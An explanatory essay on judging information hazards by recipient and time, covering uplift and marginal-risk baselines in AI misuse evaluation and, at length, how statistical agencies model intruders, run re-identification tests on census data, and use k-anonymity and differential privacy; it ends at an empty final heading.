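# Judging information hazards from AI by who receives them and when

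## What makes information hazardous, and how could that depend on who receives it?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition, which later writers quote, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom set aside false information, such as a wrong statement about a medicine, because the ways it can hurt people are obvious. An AI chatbot may give much the same answer to a chemistry teacher, a curious teenager and a person planning an attack, and its developer has to decide which answers to withhold. The developer could judge an answer by its content alone, or by what the person receiving it could do with it at that time, given their skills and equipment.

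Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards ranging from weapon blueprints to a relative giving away the result of a football match. Part of it sorts hazards by the form in which the information is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone raises the risk by pointing to information that is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to consider, so pointing out the most promising ones shortens the search.

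Suppose a manufacturer's drawing of a front-door lock shows a weak point that a person with the right tools and some practice can use to open the door. The drawing is a data hazard. Merely saying that the lock has a weak point is an idea hazard, because an experienced burglar could work out the rest. If the drawing has sat unread in a public patent file for years, a newspaper article about it creates an attention hazard.

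A locksmith who sees the drawing could already open the lock without it, and may use it to warn the owner. A burglar who has tools and practice but has never worked on this lock learns the one thing they still needed to open it. A small child can't use the drawing at all. Once the owner replaces the lock, the burglar can no longer use the drawing to open that door, even though the drawing is the same.

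Bostrom's account allows for differences between recipients. He wrote that a general idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer requires", and that the idea of a nuclear bomb is hazardous only in combination with other beliefs about physics and technology. But he was building a vocabulary. He said he would not try to estimate how common or serious the harms were, and he left it to others to compare recipients.

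In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that the right degree of secrecy is "not solely intrinsic to the information in question" but also depends on who might use or misuse it. People differ in money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in words. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. In biology, they write, the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist.

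They also consider what bad actors already know or could find out alone. Where the likely bad actors are few and highly sophisticated, they think people can share easily discovered hazards widely, because good actors benefit and the bad ones probably have the information already. Where the bad actors are many and unsophisticated, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it. For example, if a town has three master burglars who take apart every new lock the week it goes on sale, publishing a drawing of the lock does little harm and lets owners fix their doors. If the town instead has a thousand opportunists who have never taken a lock apart, the same drawing helps many of them past a step where they would have failed.

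Aird (2020) proposes a shorter, two-part test in *Information hazards*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The first part is the information's "potency", roughly how much effect it could have. The second is its "counterfactual rarity", roughly the extent to which people would lack it if the speaker kept quiet. A drawing of a bank vault's lock is more potent than a drawing of a garden shed's, and either is rarer before the manufacturer prints it in a brochure. Aird meant the test as a quick way to decide whether a case deserves further thought, since constant worry about information hazards would be paralysing. It is rougher than the scheme of Lewis and colleagues because rarity varies with the audience; every locksmith in the country may know of a weak point that no burglar has heard of. Attention hazards make rarity even harder to judge, because a file that is open to everyone is still rare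 in practice if nobody reads it.

### Uplift, baselines and two ways of counting risk

Researchers who study AI misuse call what the burglar gains *uplift*. The term most commonly means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Researchers measure it by comparing how well people do a task with an AI model and with a stated alternative, called the *baseline*. The baseline is the set of tools a person is assumed to have without the model, such as books, a search engine or the AI models of an earlier year.

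*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses the comparison as a ratio, *U* = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of a person with AI and H is the performance of the person alone. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well. In the lock example, suppose an AI model describes the weak point to anyone who asks, and each person tries the lock 100 times, first with books and a search engine and then with the model as well. The figures below are invented.

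| Person | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith | 90 | 92 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Burglar | 10 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Child | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Burglar, after the owner replaces the lock | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The same output produces four different results. The table also shows two weaknesses of the ratio. A burglar whose success rate rose from one in a thousand to five in a thousand would also score 5, though nearly every attempt would still fail. The ratio is also undefined when a person always fails without help, so it can't measure the gain of a beginner whom the model makes capable for the first time. The plain difference between the success rates works in both cases.

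Uplift concerns what people can do, while risk also depends on how likely they are to do it and how bad the result would be. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish *absolute risk*, the total amount of risk, from *marginal risk*, the difference between that total and the risk under a baseline. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data for estimating a total.

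The answer then depends on the baseline, and Williams and colleagues list several in use: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The burglar in the earlier example succeeds 50 times in 100 with the model's help, which is 40 more than with books and a search engine. Once a rival company's model gives out the same description, the first model adds nothing compared with its rival, but the burglar still gets in half the time.

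A baseline that moves forward with each release can also hide a large change. If ten successive models each add four successes, the burglar's successes rise from 10 to 50, yet no developer ever reports an increase of more than four. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when developers compare each new model with the riskiest AI already available, every model may look safe by itself while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper also found that developers are inconsistent in stating which kind of baseline they use. Some harms also grow with the number of people who use a risky model, as Williams and colleagues point out. Two models that both describe the weak point may reach more burglars than one, so a developer who reports no added risk over a competitor's model may be wrong even by that baseline.

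### The absolute view and the relative view

On the absolute view, an output is hazardous because of what it contains. On the relative view, the hazard depends on who receives the output and when, so nobody can judge it without knowing both. These views are easy to confuse with absolute and marginal risk, which are quantities. Someone who holds the relative view can still care about absolute risk, such as a burglar's total chance of getting in, as well as marginal risk, the part of that chance that the model added.

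Bostrom's definition of a data hazard comes close to the absolute view, since it covers specific data that create risk once somebody spreads them and does not mention who receives them. A practical argument for this view is that a scientist, an editor or a software filter can apply a rule about content without knowing anything about the audience. US government policy on dual-use research (research that could serve both good and harmful ends) worked this way when Lewis and colleagues described it, applying to seven listed kinds of experiment on listed organisms. They agree that regulated activities need clear lines, but they argue that one can easily imagine work outside those lines that would still produce hazardous information, and they doubt that any list could separate purely harmful biological information from the rest.

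The U.S. AI Safety Institute supports the relative view in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers. It states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" and result partly from malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints. The draft therefore asks developers to write down who might misuse a model, for what task and by what route. Several AI companies' safety policies include this exercise in some form. Carter Musheno illustrates the same idea in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington policy institute CSIS. He describes a harmful outcome as lying behind a gate at some height, which each actor tries to reach with a ladder whose existing rungs are expertise, money, materials and staff. An AI model can add rungs, but whether the actor then reaches the gate depends on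 how many were already there.

The relative view is sometimes the more lenient of the two. It would let the child see the drawing, and it would let anyone see it once every lock of that type is gone. But it can also be the stricter one. For example, a burglar who has mastered the old lock could open the new one after learning only that "the new lock uses the same cylinder as the old one". That sentence would mean nothing to the child, and a reviewer looking for dangerous content would probably pass it because it contains no instructions and names no weak point.

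Lewis and colleagues give the general form of this argument. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and each piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, which favours leniency towards beginners. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because it removes the most difficulty for someone trying to collect them all. That piece need not look alarming, and could be a broadly useful innovation or the tacit knowledge needed for a technique. An assessor who considers only beginners will miss it, because beginners lack so much else that no single piece would help them.

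Information can also become more or less hazardous over time. A drawing of a lock becomes less useful once the lock is replaced, but a cheap new tool might let thousands of people use a weakness that once took years of practice to exploit. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise considering the hazard that can be forecast as well as the present one. This matters most for information that its publisher cannot take back, because it will stay available to people with better tools than the recipients assessed at release.

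The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that organisations may be unable to simulate accurately a malicious actor's time, resources or niche expertise, and that a realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. A developer who makes wrong assumptions about the actor will misjudge the risk. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. If an assessor knows almost nothing about the recipients, following that advice means treating the output as though a capable and hostile person will read it. Judging hazards relative to recipients then gives much the same verdicts as a strict rule about content, so the practical disagreement between the two views is largely about how much an assessor can know.

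Statistical agencies have long faced a similar problem. They use a set of methods called disclosure control to stop published data from revealing facts about identifiable people. Most readers of a table of average income by occupation in a small village learn only averages, but a neighbour who knows that the village has only one dentist learns what the dentist earns. Agencies call a person who tries to learn such things an intruder, and they call what the intruder knows from elsewhere auxiliary information. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which applied Bostrom's term "information hazard" to AI, includes a model's leaking or correctly inferring private information under that term. In both fields the publisher has to judge a release by what someone else could combine with it, now or later. The comparison is looser for the harm itself, because the neighbour invades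 the dentist's privacy just by working out the figure, while the burglar still has to enter the house.

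## How do statistical agencies model the person who might attack their data?

A neighbour needs only a published average and some local knowledge to work out the village dentist's income. A credit company that wants the incomes of thousands of people needs a file of individual answers and a list of named people to compare it with. Statistical agencies release files of individual answers, called microdata, mostly to researchers. Each record describes one person without a name or address, but it may still give their age, occupation, marital status and region. Anyone who knows those facts about a particular person can look for the record that fits.

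In *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data*, Skinner distinguishes identity disclosure, in which an intruder links a known person to a record, from attribute disclosure, in which the intruder learns something about that person from the data. A company that picks out a dentist's record has identified the dentist, but it learns something new only if the record contains information it didn't already have.

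### The chance that somebody tries

In 1991 Marsh and colleagues made the case for releasing samples of anonymised records from that year's British census. They wrote the risk to a person in the file as a product of two probabilities:

pr(identification) = pr(identification | attempt) × pr(attempt)

The risk that an intruder identifies someone is the chance that anyone tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. In an invented example, if there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone looks for a given person and a 1 in 50 chance that the search works, the risk is 1 in 500. Marsh and colleagues calculated that an attempt was very unlikely to succeed, and they assumed that attempts would also be rare because such poor odds would deter people.

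The second factor is very hard to measure. Elliot, Mackey and Purdam report in *Formalizing the Selection of Key Variables in Disclosure Risk Scenarios* (2011) that agencies have therefore tended to set it at 1, assuming that somebody will certainly try. In the example, this raises the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. The assumption is cautious about the intruder's intentions, but the agency still has to decide how capable the intruder is.

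In "Scenarios of attack", published in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical disclosure control* (1999), Mark Elliot and Angela Dale argued that the first factor has no single value either, because the chance of success depends on the method and the method depends on what the intruder wants. Marsh and colleagues had analysed an intruder who holds a large database and hopes to add census answers to it, but a journalist who wants to embarrass the census office needs to find only one person, no matter who.

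### The parts of an attack scenario

Elliot and Dale's remedy was a checklist of eleven components, which an agency fills in for each intruder it imagines. The first is motivation, which they divide into a rationale, such as discrediting the census, and a goal, such as a newspaper story about a person whose record the writer has found. The intruder discloses data only as a means to the goal.

The intruder's means are skill, computing power and knowledge. They need some statistical skill to choose a matching method and interpret the results. The knowledge may come from a database or from visiting an address to see what kind of house stands there. Knowing that the target is in the file, which statisticians call response knowledge, helps a great deal. Most surveys cover a small sample, so without this knowledge, a record that seems to fit the target may belong to a similar person who took part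 when the target did not. In Skinner's example of a survey of children, parents usually have to consent and so know that their child's answers are in the data.

Opportunity means access to the file. Agencies typically give microdata only to people who sign a licence that forbids them to identify anyone. An intruder could be a licence holder, bribe or blackmail one, break into a computer, or steal a copy. Some files have so many users that Elliot and Dale think it prudent, for many kinds of attack, to assume that a determined intruder will get a copy.

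The agency then considers the type of attack. An intruder with a database can compare the whole database with the file. Others look for one specific person, for anyone they can identify, or for members of a distinctive group, such as an occupation with a public register. An intruder can also start with a striking record in the file and search for the person it describes.

In every case the intruder needs facts that appear both in the file and in what they already know. Statisticians call these facts key variables, and the facts the intruder hopes to learn target variables. In the dentist's case, age and occupation might be keys and income the target. A good key divides the population finely, contains few errors and changes little over time. The number of rooms makes a poor key because people often misreport it. Date of birth, unlike occupation, never changes. Rare values help most. In the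 British census of the time, a household without its own inside toilet stood out, but knowing that a household had one hardly helped.

Errors of this kind protect people, and so does delay. Census and survey data are often several years old before outsiders can analyse them, and by then some of the people in them have moved, married or changed jobs. Elliot and Dale call all such mismatches data divergence. *Building disclosure scenarios*, a guide from the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), reports that divergence cut the number of correct unique matches by as much as two thirds in their 1998 study. UKAN nevertheless compares this protection to the reserve in a car's petrol tank, useful as a backup but not something to rely on. For any one person, the intruder's information and the file may agree perfectly, even when both are wrong because the person told the same lie twice.

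The remaining components are how likely the intruder is to reach the goal, what would follow from success or failure, and whether the intruder could get the same thing in an easier or legal way. Elliot and Dale call this last point crucial. It is similar to the baseline in a study of uplift, since a company that can buy data on people's incomes elsewhere gains little by attacking a census. The agency uses all the components to judge how likely an attempt is. It expresses that likelihood in words because Elliot and Dale did not think anyone could put a number on it.

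The completed checklist looks very different for different people.

| | Neighbour | Journalist | Holder of a commercial database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Curiosity, or none until a record looks familiar | A story that discredits the census | Fuller information on people already listed |
| Auxiliary information | Personal knowledge of a few people | Public registers, or details of one easily found person | Names, addresses and other details of many people |
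| Method | Recognises a rare combination of facts | Looks for anyone, or for members of a distinctive group | Compares the whole database with the file |
| Success | Learning something about an acquaintance | A publishable claim, even an unverified one | Many correct matches |

The journalist can succeed without identifying anybody correctly, because a story about an unverified match could still damage public trust. A demonstration with a volunteer who had agreed to be found could do the same. A wrong match would not help the database holder, because it would make their records less accurate.

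UKAN gives the example of someone who lives next door to a 16-year-old widower with a baby. If they see a record like that while browsing a file, they may well assume it is his. UKAN calls this spontaneous recognition and considers it a small risk in a large file, because someone who knows him would have to come across his record. The guess is also less certain than it seems, because there were seven 16-year-old widowers in the UK at the 2011 census, although the baby and the location would narrow them down.

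### The data environment

To fill in the checklist, an agency has to know what intruders could find out elsewhere. For a long time researchers mostly guessed. Elliot and Dale found that one published study of disclosure risk assumed four key variables besides geography, while another assumed as many as 68. In 2009 Elaine Mackey described the concept of a data environment, which is the other information around a release that somebody could link to it. Elliot and colleagues turned the concept into a procedure for cataloguing that information, with funding from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

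Many of the relevant databases are private, so the researchers collect the forms used to gather the data. If a lender's application form asks for date of birth, job and number of children, they infer that the lender stores those answers in the same detail. They also fill in online shopping forms for a fictitious customer, stopping at the payment page. In another exercise, a researcher has a fixed time to find as much public information as possible on a few chosen variables.

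A computer program then compares the forms with the file the agency plans to release and finds the most detailed version of each variable that the two have in common. If the lender records dates of birth and the file gives ages in five-year bands, an intruder at the lender could match people on those bands. The agency can run the comparison for one company or for a whole sector, such as banking.

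Elliot and colleagues also score public sources by the effort it takes to use them. A source gets 1 to 4 points for how people reach it, 1 to 3 for how much of it they can see at once, and 1 to 3 for price. A register scores 6 if it is available only online (2 points), can be searched only by name and returns several similar names (2), and charges a moderate fee (2). That puts it in the middle band, while a score of 8 or more would put it in the most demanding one. An agency can then imagine one intruder who uses only the low-effort sources and another who can use them all, and derive a separate list of key variables for each.

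The paper calls its scoring rudimentary, but the scoring makes the assessment depend on both the attacker and the date. If the owner of a paper register in a central records office puts it online, the register's score falls, and a poorly resourced intruder gains new key variables even though the census file has not changed. Such a catalogue therefore needs periodic review.

### How often is a match correct?

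With a list of key variables, an agency can estimate the first factor in Marsh and colleagues' formula. It can count the people who are unique in the population on those variables, since a match with such a person must be correct if the data contain no errors. Skinner and Elliot (2002), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, argue that this approach is too optimistic because it ignores people who share their combination of facts with only one or two others. An intruder choosing between two people will be right half the time.

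Their own measure supposes that an intruder picks people at random from the population and looks each one up in the file, until exactly one record fits. The measure is the probability that this record really belongs to the person the intruder picked. An agency can estimate it from the file alone:

estimate = π*n*₁ / (π*n*₁ + 2(1 − π)*n*₂)

Here π is the share of the population in the file, *n*₁ is the number of records whose combination of key variables appears only once in the file, and *n*₂ is the number of combinations that appear exactly twice.

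The formula comes from a simulated attack. The agency removes a record from the file and treats it as the intruder's target. A person picked at random is in the file with probability π, so the agency puts the record back with that probability and then looks for a match. A unique record gives a match only if the agency put it back, and that match is correct. A record from a pair gives a single match only if the agency left it out, and that match is with the other record in the pair, which belongs to the wrong person.

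Suppose a 2% sample contains 1,000 unique records and 500 pairs. If the agency runs the simulated attack once for every record, the unique records will give on average 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 correct matches, and the 1,000 records in pairs will give 1,000 × 0.98 = 980 wrong ones. An intruder who finds a single matching record will therefore have the right person an estimated 20 / (20 + 980) = 2% of the time. With 50 pairs instead of 500, the estimate would be 20 / (20 + 98), or about 17%. Pairs suggest that people who look unique in the file have doubles in the wider population, so a match is more likely to be correct when there are fewer pairs.

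Skinner and Elliot tried the method on 1991 census data for about 450,000 people in one area of Great Britain. They chose age, sex, marital status, ethnic group, economic status and country of birth as keys, based on Elliot and Dale's scenarios. Across all 50 possible samples of one person in 50, the true probability ranged from 4.1% to 4.6%. The estimates were right on average to within 0.1 percentage points.

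These figures apply to a stranger who searches at random and doesn't know who is in the file, and other people face different odds. For a single record, Skinner gives the chance of a correct match as 1/*F*, where *F* is the number of people in the population who fit the record. Suppose a country has seven 16-year-old widowers and a national file contains one of them, with no other details that narrow him down. Someone who lives next door to one of the seven and guesses that the record is his has a 1 in 7 chance of being right. If the widower has mentioned that he took part in the survey, the neighbour can be certain, barring errors in the data, even if the average chance of a correct match across the file is 2%.

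### Recruiting people to attack the data

Agencies can also study how people would attack the data by running an intruder test, in which recruits try to identify people in the data and the agency checks their claims. A thorough test is slow. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) reports that in one test, gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months. It recommends such tests only for new situations where the usual risk measures are hard to calibrate.

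British officials had a legal reason to want this kind of evidence. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, requested detailed abortion statistics under freedom of information law. The Department of Health withheld counts below ten, fearing that readers could learn about individual women. In 2011 the High Court decided that the statistics were not personal data. According to Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, the department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could identify the women strongly influenced the decision.

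Tudor and colleagues ran a test at ONS before it published the 2011 census tables. ONS had protected the tables by limiting their detail and by record swapping, which meant exchanging a small proportion of households, mostly unusual ones, with similar households elsewhere. If a table showed one widowed dentist in a neighbourhood, readers could not be sure that the dentist lived there. Official policy allowed counts as small as one if there was "sufficient uncertainty" about them. Tudor and colleagues took this to mean that, at a minimum, most claims to have found somebody should be wrong.

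The team recruited 18 intruders from within ONS, including one external contractor, because only people with security clearance could see unpublished census data. Each intruder chose an area and received tables for it from the 89 that ONS thought likely to be riskiest. Some tables covered neighbourhoods with as few as 40 households. The intruders had about three and a half hours, one laptop with the tables, another with internet access, and up to £50 for websites that charge for personal details. They wrote down whom they had found and how confident they were, and the team checked each claim against the scanned census forms.

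The intruders made more than 50 claims in total, between zero and eight each. Tudor and colleagues withheld the exact counts to protect confidentiality, but their percentages imply that about 45% of the claims were correct. Intruders were right 61% of the time about themselves and their families, and 36% of the time about neighbours. Those who felt 80 to 100% confident were right 47% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were only fairly sure, although these groups were small. Some intruders were wrong even about themselves, and a common reason for errors was forgetting what they or their household had written on the form. Only one claim came from finding someone on the internet and then looking for them in the tables, and it was wrong. Intruders very rarely thought they had learned anything new about the person they had found.

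Overall the tables passed, because more than half of the intruders' claims were wrong. They would have failed if judged only on claims about the intruders' own households and families. ONS had less reason to worry about those claims because its policy focused on new facts, and recognising a relative in a table does not by itself reveal anything new about that person.

ONS used the results to decide which tables to review before publication. In an earlier test, students attacking Ministry of Justice data on reoffending matched a profile to an offender named on a local news website, so the ministry made the data less detailed before releasing them.

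The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), endorsed the census test as showing that the risk of re-identification was manageable. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a test in which 18 people had half a day each and nearly all of them worked for the office whose work they were testing. Tudor and colleagues list most of these limits. They also deliberately excluded privately held information, so the test did not simulate an attack by a credit company with a national database.

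For the 2021 census, ONS let users build their own tables online, which gave intruders another way to identify people. Somebody could request one table of residents aged 16 to 64 and another of those aged 16 to 65, then subtract the first from the second to isolate the only 65-year-old. As ONS explains in *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023), it therefore added small random changes to the counts, altering around 14% of them in a typical dataset. It also swapped the locations of between 7% and 10% of households, and its software blocks tables that are too sparse. ONS keeps secret its exact criteria for a risky household, because they might help an intruder undo the protection.

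ONS gave the intruders much longer this time. Thirty of the 51 staff it recruited took part over three weeks, alongside their normal duties, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026). They made 81 claims, and 40 (49%) were correct. By the 2011 standard, one more correct claim would have meant failure. The small rise from about 45% is poor evidence that the newer protections were weaker, because the tables, the time allowed and the people all differed. Most claims (59) were again about family and friends.

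### The motivated intruder

The abortion case also influenced the ICO, which cited it in a 2012 code of practice. The code recommended that organisations test anonymised data against a "motivated intruder". As Tudor and colleagues summarise it, this is a person who starts without prior knowledge, wants to identify somebody and takes all reasonable steps to do so. The person is reasonably competent and can use investigative techniques, but has no specialist hacking skills or equipment. Tudor and colleagues found the wording open to interpretation, and took competence to mean being able to read census tables and search the web.

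A single standard person is much easier to use than a separate eleven-part scenario for everyone who might be interested in the data. But many of the people in those scenarios don't fit the standard. A professional hacker has more skill, and a neighbour, colleague or relative has more knowledge. Someone who recognises a record by accident has no motive. The database holder is a doubtful case, since a company's customer list is prior knowledge that the public can't look up. The law that governs ONS has a similar gap, because it covers people whom a reader could identify by combining official statistics with other published information, which excludes a private customer list.

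The verdict on the 2011 census depended largely on the ICO's assumption that an intruder has no prior knowledge. In all but one of the claims, the intruder said they already knew the person, so an intruder without that knowledge would have had almost nothing to report. Tudor and colleagues therefore called the result positive under the standard and concluded that correctly identifying anyone without personal knowledge was virtually impossible. That is less reassuring for a woman who wants to keep an illness from her family, because they already know her. However, claims based on sensitive tables, such as those on health, were correct even less often than the rest.

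An agency could widen the profile to include relatives, colleagues and companies, but it would have to withhold more data with each addition. Skinner points out that, on most definitions, an agency can remove the risk entirely only by releasing nothing. Some statisticians have instead looked for guarantees that don't assume a particular intruder.

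## Does disclosure control itself judge risk relative to an attacker?

Researchers disagree about whether an assessment should start from the intruder. Smith (2011), in *Aspects of Statistical Disclosure Control*, takes the intruder's perspective and argues that measures of risk should be based on what an intruder can infer. *The future of statistical disclosure control* explains that statistical agencies mostly alter a file and then measure the remaining risk. Computer scientists, by contrast, have devised conditions that limit the risk in advance.

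One of these conditions, *k*-anonymity, requires at least *k* records to share each combination of key variables. If *k* is 10, an intruder who knows somebody's key variables can't narrow the search to fewer than ten records. But the agency still has to guess which facts the intruder knows, and the ten people may all have the same secret. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of data showing that all ten 43-year-old men of one ethnic background in a postcode have cancer. Anyone who knows one of these men can learn his diagnosis without finding his record.

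### Why no useful release can teach nothing new

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius wrote that a disclosure has taken place if a release lets someone determine a fact about a person "more accurately than is possible without access" to it. His definition doesn't mention an intruder's skill or motives. If a neighbour could only guess that a dentist earns between 60,000 and 120,000, and a released table narrows this to between 80,000 and 90,000, that is a disclosure.

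Later writers turned the definition into the ideal that a database should teach people nothing about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) treats this familiar wording as a paraphrase. Dalenius didn't expect agencies to achieve this ideal. According to the history in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), he considered eliminating disclosure "not operationally feasible" because it would restrict too severely what agencies could publish.

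In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release can meet the ideal against every possible intruder. In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If that average is 66 inches (an invented figure), that person can work out from the database that Gross is 64 inches tall. Someone with only the average learns nothing about her, and someone with only the comparison learns relatively little. Gross's height can be learned this way even if she isn't in the database, so she can't protect herself by refusing to take part.

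The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, relies on a kind of code. A useful release contains something readers couldn't have predicted, and a person who already knows the data can use it as the key to encode a secret. Suppose the last digit of a published total is 7, and the secret is that the dentist has 4 children. The insider adds the two numbers and passes on only the last digit of the sum, 1. Before publication, the 1 is useless because it fits any number of children from 0 to 9. After publication, the reader can work out that only 4 added to 7 gives a number ending in 1. The proof also covers releases with random errors, provided the figures stay close enough to the truth to be useful.

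In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), Dwork and Naor concede that this intruder is "arguably contrived". Few people receive coded messages from someone who has seen the confidential data. The theorem shows that a dangerous piece of auxiliary information always exists, but not that anybody is likely to have it. In practice, the theorem means that nobody can find every hazard by inspecting the release. A table of average heights is harmless to Gross unless a reader also holds the other fact. The agency can't keep the table from that reader, because it publishes the same table to everyone. The sender of an encrypted message, by contrast, can give the intended recipient a key that an eavesdropper lacks.

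### A promise that holds for any intruder

Dwork responded by changing what the agency promises. Since it can't promise Gross that nobody will learn her height, it promises instead that her decision to take part will make little difference to what anybody learns. This is differential privacy. A randomised procedure *K*, which turns data into published results, satisfies it if

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

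for every set of possible results *S* and every two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ by one person's record. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more.

Dwork imagines an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross. Suppose that without her record there is a 10% chance of a result that leads the insurer to refuse her. Adding her record can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, so it could rise to about 11% if ε is 0.1, or about 27% if ε is 1.

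Agencies can meet the condition by adding random noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise only has to be large enough to hide a difference of 1. With ε at 0.1, Dwork's method adds or subtracts about 10 on average. If an agency publishes a count of 20, that result is only about 1.1 times as likely when the true count is 13 as when it is 12, so a reader can hardly tell whether the thirteenth person is there. An error of 10 would make a count of 12 useless, but it would matter little in a count of a city's 100,000 people.

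The inequality does not depend on what the intruder knows. It holds even for someone who has the record of every other person in the data, and a new register obtained ten years later cannot weaken it. The agency can therefore work out how strong the protection is without cataloguing outside databases. It does have to keep track of its own releases, because their values of ε add up, so two releases at 0.1 have a combined ε of 0.2. Groups also get less protection than individuals. For a family of five, the limit at ε = 0.1 is e^0.5, or about 1.65.

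Differential privacy does not prevent the disclosure of Gross's height, because the average would be almost the same without her. It also does not stop an insurer from charging smokers more after a study links smoking to cancer. Jarmin and colleagues regard such general knowledge as the purpose of statistics, and point out that a smoker who never joined the study faces the same increase.

The definition also leaves the agency to choose ε. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) compares ε to a "turning knob" that comes with no immediate guidance on how to set it. An agency could set it so high that the promise gives almost no protection and still truthfully report that it uses differential privacy.

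In 2011 the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy's promise depends on an assumption. It hides the evidence of someone's participation only if people's records are independent of one another. Otherwise, a person's participation can leave traces in other people's records. In their example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two form a link that remains even if Bob's record is deleted. The same problem arises when a disease runs in a family, because three siblings' records reveal something about the fourth.

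Defenders reply that differential privacy never guaranteed protection against such inferences. Frank McSherry, one of its inventors, questioned whether people should expect privacy for everything others can infer about them, since a rule against inference would also stop scientists from learning from data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* explains that differential privacy limits the effect of including a person's record, whatever the intruder knows, but that limiting what an intruder can infer about the person requires assumptions about the intruder or the data. The dispute is therefore largely about which of these limits people mean by privacy.

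### Three ways to measure the same release

Differential privacy doesn't depend on the attacker, but it still compares two cases: the release, and the same release without one person's record. Dalenius instead compared the world with the release to the world without it. Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, examine both comparisons and an absolute measure, the chance that an attacker ends up knowing the secret. The invented figures below show how sure an attacker is of a secret about one person in the data.

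| Release | Before the release | After the release | After the same release without the person's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national head count with a large random error | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A study linking smoking to cancer | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| The average income of dentists in a village that has only one | 5% | 100% | 5% |

In the top row, the attacker is a neighbour who already knew almost everything. An absolute measure gives this release a risk of 90%, although the neighbour learned nothing from it. An agency that used this measure and accounted for attackers like the neighbour could hardly publish anything. The before-and-after comparison corrects this, but it still counts the smoking study as a ten-point disclosure. Only the comparison with and without the person's record gives both releases a risk of zero and still detects the threat to the dentist.

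V. Joseph Hotz and colleagues called for a moratorium on differential privacy and proposed an absolute measure instead. They compared it to the probability that a patient will die within a certain number of months, which the patient clearly wants to know. Jarmin and colleagues accept the analogy but extend it. A doctor choosing a treatment asks how much it would change that probability, and the best evidence comes from a trial in which some patients receive a placebo. In this analogy, differential privacy compares the treated patients with the placebo group.

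Jarmin and colleagues score the approaches against a list of requirements, and the comparison behind differential privacy meets the most. This result depends partly on which requirements they chose. One is that learning a general fact about a population must not count as a breach, which is almost what differential privacy assumes from the start. They were also defending a method that their own agency had just used. But their argument against the absolute measure doesn't depend on the scoring, because the neighbour in the top row is a problem for that measure whichever requirements are listed.

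They also argue against planning for a single attacker. A large online retailer already has millions of customers' names, addresses and purchases, but other attackers don't, and they would learn a great deal if an agency published such details. An agency that thinks only of the retailer might conclude that publishing them is harmless because they are "already out there". AI developers could make the same mistake when they report marginal risk, if their baseline includes material that only some attackers can get.

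Differential privacy limits a ratio that, like the uplift ratio, does not account for the starting point. Jarmin and colleagues concede that a tenfold increase in an attacker's confidence may be acceptable when it starts at 1 in 10,000, but less so when it starts higher. An agency that wants to know how much harm a release could do therefore still needs to estimate the absolute risk, and to do that it must consider who the attacker is.

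### The reconstructed census

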